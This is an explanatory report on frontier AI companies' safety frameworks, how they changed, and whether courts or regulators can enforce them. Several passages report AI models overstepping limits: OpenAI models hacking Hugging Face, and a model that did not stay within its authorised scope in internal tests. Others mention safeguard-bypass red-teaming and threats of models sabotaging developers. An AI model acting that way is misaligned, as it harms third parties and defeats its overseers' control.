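# Are frontier AI companies' responsible scaling policies binding, and how can a breach of a security tier be detected?

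## What do frontier AI companies promise in their safety frameworks?

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on the protections it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, five of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have each written one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and people now often use that name for all such frameworks. The frameworks deal with catastrophic harms, such as biological attacks or AI systems that sabotage their developers' work. They began as voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still used the word "voluntary" when it announced the third major version of its own.

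Some of the promises concern model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with fairly ordinary software and enough computing power. A company that keeps the weights on guarded servers and has customers send in requests can filter those requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights avoids these controls. He can run the model on his own machines and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The company cannot recall the copy, and it may not notice the theft because the original stays in place. In the October 2024 edition of its policy, Anthropic (2024) told its evaluators to assume that theft was possible and therefore to test models without safety training.

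### If a model can do X, protection Y must be in place

In most frameworks, the company's central promise is to apply stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability. In the 2024 edition of its framework, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model reached that threshold, the company would apply its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards, one against misuse by customers and one against theft of the model's weights. This design lets companies commit to protections in advance without anyone having to agree now on how dangerous future models will be.

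Anthropic also set out how it would determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Staff first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had tested in full. A model qualified if there had been a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computing power spent on training with gains in the efficiency of the methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Staff then assessed the model comprehensively. They mapped the ways someone could do harm with it, ran tests, tried to draw out whatever capabilities a realistic attacker could, and forecast informally how more training would change the results. If the company could not show that the model was well below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Staff would then write a further report arguing that the protections met the required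 standard. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, recounts that in the first edition of the policy Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, a promise it dropped in February 2026.

These conditional commitments work only if somebody can tell when the condition has been met, which is difficult. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for automated research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. In the policy's example, computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold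 gain (9 × 9). The doubling is measured against the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of that assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written together with a bot, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not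 meet the threshold. The next day it told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Still, the trigger is an estimated ratio of about 2 against an imagined baseline, so the outcome depends heavily on who judges whether it has been met.

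### From one company's policy to an international pledge

OpenAI followed Anthropic in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in several risk categories and said it would deploy only those rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

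Later that month the British and South Korean governments, hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. It was also to explain how the company would stay below those thresholds, including through robust security for unreleased model weights, and what it would do if a model exceeded one. In the extreme case, the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

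Signatories of the pledge also agreed to assign internal responsibility for their frameworks and to be open about how they carried them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in checking their adherence. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the governments set no penalty and created no inspector. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework and xAI published a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025, around the deadline. GovAI notes that legislators in California, New York and the European Union later used the frameworks as a foundation for regulation.

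The frameworks keep changing. Anthropic lists nine editions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, seems to have still been the latest in mid-November. Zinner checked the company's policy page then and found nothing dated after its August risk assessment.

### Who decides, and who can change the text

A safety framework can contain commitments, goals and recommendations. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic makes commitments about governance and reporting. For example, it will publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and the protections in place, every three to six months. It sets out its plans for better protection in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals and expressly not as "hard commitments". The policy also makes recommendations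 for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these alone, because a company that held back while others raced ahead might leave the world less safe.

At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's plan for itself includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of critical AI development. Security strong enough to stop very capable attackers appears only among the industry recommendations, so the November announcement did not by itself oblige Anthropic to reach it. Even some firm-sounding commitments give Anthropic an alternative to full compliance. For example, it undertakes to keep its practice in line with the protections it describes in a Risk Report or else to track and report noteworthy departures.

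The table compares the five companies. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe 2025 editions, which later revisions may have changed.

| Company and framework | How it words its promises | Who decides on compliance | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Commitments on governance and reporting, goals for protections, recommendations for the industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust |
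| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Commitments to have sufficient safeguards at "High" and "Critical" capability | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees | OpenAI's leadership, by the same route |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Protocols, with recommended security levels | Google's internal governance bodies | Google |
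| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Processes, with thresholds for withholding a release or stopping development | A leadership team | Meta |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Plans and intentions, with some numerical targets | xAI | xAI |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out its policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The Trust must approve a Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. This check is unusual, but in all five frameworks the company judges its own compliance, and no regulator or outside auditor has a vote.

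### Three senses of "binding"

People who disagree about whether these policies are binding often mean different things by "binding". A promise is legally enforceable if someone can get a court or regulator to uphold it. It is binding inside the company if the company's governance prevents managers or staff from setting it aside as they please. It is binding in practice if it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

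The clearest legal obligation connected to Anthropic's policy is owed to the company by the outside experts who review its Risk Reports. They accept a duty to keep confidential information secret, and Anthropic could presumably sue a reviewer who broke it. The rule on amendments binds the company internally, since the chief executive cannot change the policy without the board's approval.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced steps the company was taking voluntarily in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, which Amodei said freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Version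 3.4 contains no 14-day waiting period, but the wait will change what Anthropic's researchers can do with a new model if the company keeps to it. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended.

So a promise can change what a company does even if no court or governance rule enforces it. Conversely, if a company signs a contract with a customer to keep an existing safeguard that it would have kept anyway, the customer can sue over a breach, but the promise hasn't changed what the company does, and the board may never have seen it. A rule that the board must approve amendments binds management, but if the board agrees with management, it will approve them and the rule will have little effect beyond requiring its signature.

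Anthropic intends its Roadmap goals to bind it only in practice. It hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" for awkward work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. The company reports one success in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched or beat all the participants in its public bounty programme, and it marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. This is encouraging, but Anthropic graded its own work, and an outsider cannot tell whether the company would have built the method without the public goal.

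In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic has supplemented its RSP with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from the RSP. The promises the public knows may therefore be in a different document from those a regulator can act on. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism by pointing to Anthropic's practice, listing costly steps it had taken, such as delaying the model Mythos.

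### Security tiers and the meaning of compliance

Companies usually promise to protect model weights at a particular security tier, a named level of protection defined by the attackers it should withstand. A widely used scale from the research organisation RAND runs from SL1, protection against amateurs, to SL5, protection against the most capable states. In 2024, Anthropic described its ASL-3 Security Standard as high protection against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, but left the most sophisticated state-backed operations out of scope. A theft therefore does not necessarily break the company's promise, because the thief may be an attacker the company never claimed to stop.

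A company can therefore also comply in one respect and fail in another. Procedural compliance means carrying out the steps the policy prescribes, such as modelling threats, planning audits and writing reports, while substantive compliance means providing the level of protection the policy claims. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, in October 2024, it admitted to finishing a round of evaluations three days late, a procedural lapse that seems unlikely to have made any model less safe. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, which is closer to a substantive failure. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but a test that misses a dangerous ability can leave a model under protections that are too weak, even when the company has completed every required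 step.

It is more worrying for security if a company completes every prescribed step but still has a gap that would let an ordinary criminal group copy the model weights. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but says the reviewer will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

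## What have companies done when a promise became hard to keep?

A promise about dangerous future models is easy to keep until such models arrive. Anthropic has been making these promises the longest, and it has twice amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove one before it became hard to keep. Critics see these changes as broken promises, while Anthropic sees them as corrections to a policy it always meant to revise.

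### Defining ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3

Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASL) 2 and 3 in the first edition of its policy, in September 2023, but left the higher levels undefined. It wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to a threshold. If Anthropic defined ASL-4 early, it would not have to settle the rules while a finished and valuable model was waiting for release.

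Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025. It explained in the changelog that keeping the promise "would add unnecessary complexity", because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, at which point it would have had to fulfil the old promise.

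*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a newsletter article published by Obsolete on the day of the release, brought the gap to public notice. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, after which "ASL" referred to sets of safeguards instead of models. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed warning sign evaluations were still missing. The headline's "quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic had left the change off the main version history on its website but had recorded it in the policy's changelog and in a marked-up comparison of the texts.

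Anthropic did not do what it had promised in 2023, but this did not breach the policy in force in May 2025, which no longer contained the promise. The practical damage was probably small. The company said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, and it may well have been right, but the missing evaluations would have given outsiders a way to check that statement.

### The promise to hold back unsafe models

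The promise to hold back unsafe models was the core of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic removed those words in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

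The promise always had an exception. In the first edition, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second edition widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its own protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had reason to use the exception.

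Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong protections but could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises more modest protections whatever rivals do, and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic still promises to keep up its ASL-3 protections, but security against state-level thieves, roughly RAND's SL4, is now something it recommends for the industry instead of a future obligation of its own. It also dropped a promise to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher.

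Appendix A of the policy still contains a few promises to delay, all of which depend on competitors. The table lists them as of version 3.4, where a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
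| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

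Anthropic therefore has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or if all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. It doesn't have to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that case, it promises to try to copy better protections where doing so is not too burdensome, but it can otherwise continue. Both conditions for delay also require evidence about competitors that Anthropic says it will often lack.

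One of the two conditions in the "in the lead" scenario may already be met. Zinner reports that Anthropic based its November statement to investors about the automated-research threshold on models it expected to build, which could count as being about to develop a highly capable model. But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote later that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, describes Appendix A as a signal of intentions and thinks both its benefits and its drawbacks are "pretty low".

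Anthropic's amendment procedure allows changes as large as this one. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a change, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The company need not give advance notice, and the Trust has no veto. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust anyway.

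Karnofsky rejects the complaint that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. A process this slow probably stops casual changes. But everyone whose agreement he needed was part of the company's own governance, so the process offers little protection against a change that management and the board both want.

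### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic mainly makes a collective action argument that if one company held back alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic added in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its announcement of the change, that its thresholds had turned out far vaguer than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence would have had trouble persuading rivals or governments to follow, and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. The protections required at the higher levels might also be beyond any one company. RAND calls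 SL5 "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky, giving his own views, is less regretful. He never thought it wise for a company to bind itself to pause alone. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves in that time without stopping development, potentially for years, or restricting it heavily enough to have a similar effect. He also thought that a company that stopped while the evidence was still ambiguous would look alarmist and mostly help its rivals raise money and recruit.

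Karnofsky argues that the promise was damaging Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Everyone involved knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would require a ruinous pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the protections were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. If he is right about the pressure, the old promise was binding in practice, but it also put pressure on the assessments that were supposed to trigger it. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, when no automatic pause was attached, fits his account. But this is only one case, and the declaration had far milder consequences for the company than it would have had under the old rules.

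Critics object more to what Anthropic let people believe about its old policy than to the merits of the new one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. According to the commenter, employees also told them to hold Anthropic to its thresholds and said the company was ready to pause if it could not secure itself against state-backed hackers. The commenter had thought that level of security was unachievable and had predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. The commenter also says that others frequently dismissed or insulted people who pointed out that the company could revise the policy.

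This is one person's recollection of private conversations, but Karnofsky concedes much of it. He says it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The defence that the policy always contained an amendment clause is therefore correct about the text and weak about the conduct. People decided how far to trust Anthropic, and perhaps whether to work there, partly on what its staff told them the text meant. (Whether such reliance has any legal effect is a separate matter.)

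GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably after studying it closely. They accept that the collective action problem is real. They had also thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so losing the promise worried them less than it worried others. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then invoked the exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred an openly weaker promise, accompanied by Risk Reports and a public roadmap, to a strong one that Anthropic would not keep.

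They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and a report that calls the risk high while justifying a release will not get the same attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reporting. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and should campaign harder for regulation if it believed its own argument about collective action. Amodei has since moved towards their position on regulation. His November essay proposes that regulators should be able to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*.

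### What rivals allow themselves

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made its protections depend on other companies. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

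Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, is looser. The company describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer applies them, and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The clause doesn't require Google to wait until a rival releases something, or to announce that a rival has influenced its decision. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. It explained its reasons more fully but drew much more criticism, perhaps because Google had never given the impression that it would stop even if others didn't.

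OpenAI's conditions are the most useful to an outsider because the company would have to tell the public that it was lowering a requirement. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether the overall risk had risen.

### Late documents at xAI and Google

Companies have also missed promises that were much easier to keep than a pause. When xAI published its draft framework in February 2025, it said it would produce a revised version within three months, but it had not done so by the end of May. It released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July and published the finished framework in August. xAI only had to finish a document, and neither rivals nor unsettled science forced the delay. The Seoul pledge carried no penalty for lateness.

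Google's case is more disputable. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a major model. Obsolete notes that the first report came weeks later, in April, and was light on detail. Google said that the March release was experimental and that fuller documentation would follow when the model became generally available. That August, a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them.

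The Seoul pledge of openness set no deadline for companies to publish their tests of a particular model, so Google can claim to have kept to the pledge's wording. Its critics have the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose, because the public could use or misuse the model from the day of its "experimental" release.

### Restraint that cost something

The clearest case of a framework changing a company's conduct is Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this, and it called the step "precautionary and provisional". Under its policy at the time, that doubt was enough to count the model as over the threshold. The framework therefore required the step, but Anthropic's own staff judged when they could no longer rule the danger out.

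Compliance took work across the company. Engineers had to build classifiers into the products to screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, or decided who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to misuse without something very like the policy, though he is unsure that this was the best use of everyone's effort. The commenter on his post thinks the benefit was much smaller, guessing that about ten hours' work can still get around any model's safeguards, but admits to having thought about the question for only about five hours. The policy's influence on security is harder to judge. Karnofsky says staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered sophisticated employees with access to the model weights, a group that Anthropic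 explicitly excluded that same month.

OpenAI slowed its training in 2026 for more mixed reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) mentions that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI says the pause covered two weeks of training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and that its largest planned run waited until 28 August. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches "Critical" capability. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached that level in hacking. The framework thus gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but the break-in was more pressing, and management decided which training to stop and for how long.

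The Wall Street Journal then reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern what a model can do, not whether it tends to exceed its instructions. The framework also asks for safeguards against models that act against their developer's wishes, so it could have justified the decision too. But the decision looks more like a judgement by management that the model was not fit to sell.

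Anthropic disclosed in its October share prospectus that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the weights against theft. It warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the start of training from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that both announcements describe the same delay, and the dates and reasons match well enough that they should probably be counted as one. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if he was dissatisfied with progress in January, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

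Version 3.4 did not require the delay. Anthropic's plan for itself at the automated-research threshold does not include halting training, and the company disclosed the delay two weeks before it told investors that it had met the threshold. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has said explicitly that it remains free to pause "even if not required by the RSP", and management used that freedom here. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly and alone because of a policy like this one. The delay does not contradict his prediction, since Anthropic slowed down alone for other reasons.

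Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also delayed the general release of some new models until its systems for catching misuse improved. At least for some models, Anthropic was now voluntarily doing roughly what it had promised in 2023 and stopped promising in February.

It is unclear how much Anthropic lost through its restraint. Business Today reports that the company had moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 in that direction. Smaller research continued during the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had released new versions of its main models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November, so the products that would earn money that quarter were on time. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of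 the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless of what Amodei wrote. Anthropic may have lost more by holding back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Outsiders cannot check the six-week delay directly, because only Anthropic saw the original date for the training run and only Anthropic will know when the run begins. Even Tech Trenches believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

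In the same essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out. The 2023 promise came with thresholds and tests, and the board had to approve any change to it. Amodei makes the new promise in a parenthesis and can revise it in another essay without such approval.

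## Can anyone enforce a voluntary framework in court?

Under American law, publishing a policy does not by itself oblige a company to follow it. Anyone who wants a court to enforce a safety framework needs a legal claim, and most of these claims belong to particular people, such as customers, shareholders or the officials who police advertising. A few states have passed laws about AI frameworks, but older rules on contracts, false advertising and fraud also apply to AI companies. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a company broke its safety framework, so the closest comparisons are cases about privacy policies, encryption and defence contractors' security scores.

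An invented case shows how the routes differ. On 1 March a company states in a published report that its newest model's weights "are protected to Tier 3". Under its framework, Tier 3 requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights out of the secure servers. An engineer had switched that rule off in January, and nobody restored it until May, although nobody stole anything.

### Facts, plans and opinions

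The company in this example made a statement of fact on a known date, and anyone who obtains its records can check whether the statement was true that day. If the company had written "we aim to reach Tier 3 by March", a plaintiff would have to show that it never had that aim or that it hid facts that made the aim unrealistic. Missing the deadline would not be enough, because companies often fail to do what they planned without committing fraud.

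Statements of opinion fall somewhere in between. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about investors, the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume the company had some basis for it. A company that says it believes its weights meet a security tier could mislead people in the same way if nobody had checked. Even after a check, engineers can honestly disagree about whether a set of protections would stop a skilled criminal group. The claim in the invented case is easier to attack because the framework names a control that was off.

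Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary. This supports the argument that the company never took on a contractual duty, but it is no defence to a false statement about what the company has already done. Similarly, calling a policy "subject to change" lets a company weaken its future promises, but does not excuse a statement that was false when the company made it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. Gateway had promised not to share customers' details but rented them to marketers anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. It settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting them.

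Companies often mix facts and plans in the same document. In the overview of its safety work, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. A plaintiff would first have to establish which commitments Anthropic claimed to be meeting and which it was only working towards.

### Contract and reliance

To win a claim for breach of contract, a plaintiff must show that the parties agreed on a definite promise, that each gave something in return, that the company broke its promise and, to recover more than a token sum, that the plaintiff lost something as a result. Claims based on published policies tend to fail at the first step. When passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their booking data to NASA despite its online privacy policy, a federal court in Minnesota held in 2004 that the policy was a general statement and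 not a contract. The passengers had not claimed to have read it. In a similar case against JetBlue in New York in 2005, the judge was willing to treat the privacy policy as a possible contract, but the passengers lost because they could not show any financial loss.

If a subscriber sued over the missing control, the company would point out that the subscriber had agreed to its terms of service, which probably don't mention Tier 3, and had received the service as usual.

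Promissory estoppel lets courts enforce some promises without a contract. The plaintiff must show that the company made a clear promise and should have expected people to rely on it, that the plaintiff reasonably did so, and that injustice would follow if the court did not enforce the promise. In court, the complaint that Anthropic employees told people the company was ready to pause would be a claim of this kind. Someone who turned down a better-paid job because a manager gave them that assurance would meet at least some of these requirements, but merely thinking better of the company would not be enough.

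Anthropic would probably argue that nobody could reasonably rely on a policy that it had openly reserved the right to amend. The Supreme Court of California considered a comparable promise in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell had promised its managers other work if their jobs disappeared, as long as its business plans did not change materially. It dropped the policy about six years later. The court held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned. Anthropic kept its promise to pause in force for almost two and a half years, which may count as a reasonable time, but its amendment procedure does not require advance notice.

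An employee who sued because the company had persuaded them to change jobs would probably recover only lost pay, even if they won. A judge is very unlikely to order the company to stop training a model on that basis. Estoppel is also a poor fit for the invented case, because "are protected to Tier 3" is a claim about the present, not a promise. The employee could sue for misrepresentation instead, but would still need to have lost something by believing the claim.

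### Promises written into signed contracts

A company can make part of its framework a legal duty by copying it into a contract with a customer. If a bank's contract said that the company would maintain Tier 3, the bank could prove a breach by showing that the two-person rule required by Tier 3 was off, without having to argue that a web page was an offer.

The bank would have trouble proving damages, though. Stealing the weights would not necessarily expose any of the bank's data, and in this case nobody stole them. Unless the contract set a fixed penalty, the bank could probably do little more than cancel, if the contract allowed it, or demand an inspection. Software suppliers also usually cap what they owe for a breach. But IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "our contractual protections and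 insurance may be insufficient".

Contracts with the federal government are riskier for the company because of the False Claims Act. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, must prove that the company knowingly made a false claim for payment, or a false statement supporting one, and that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard, such as certifying a control without checking it. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a successful whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

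Defence contractors have already paid to settle cases much like the invented one. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon for its compliance with a list of security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside firm later calculated the score at −142. MORSECORP took almost a year to correct it, and by then it had received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025. In the same year, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over alleged security weaknesses in systems it sold to federal agencies. The Justice Department said that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems.

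If the contract required Tier 3, the government might well win a case over the missing control. The company would argue that the control was not material, especially if the agency knew about similar gaps and kept paying. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated such continued payment as strong evidence that a requirement was not material. The government's case would be much weaker if the contract covered only access to the model, not the security of its weights.

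### Deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that a consumer lost money. But only the FTC can sue under Section 5.

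It has used this power against companies' claims about their own security for more than twenty years.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2002) | It took reasonable measures to protect personal information in its Passport login service | It lacked adequate procedures to prevent and detect unauthorised access; the FTC knew of no theft | A 20-year order, with an outside assessment every two years |
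| Wyndham (2012–2015) | It protected hotel guests' data by industry-standard practices | It had basic gaps, such as unencrypted card data, and hackers broke in three times | A 20-year order, with annual audits of card security |
| Henry Schein (2016) | Its dental software provided industry-standard encryption | The software used a weaker way of scrambling the data | A $250,000 payment and a duty to notify customers |
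| Uber (2017–2018) | It closely monitored employees' access to personal data | It had stopped using its automated monitoring system after less than a year | A 20-year order, with an outside assessment every two years |
| Zoom (2020–2021) | It encrypted meetings end to end | Zoom held keys that could have given it access to the meetings | An order to run a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years |

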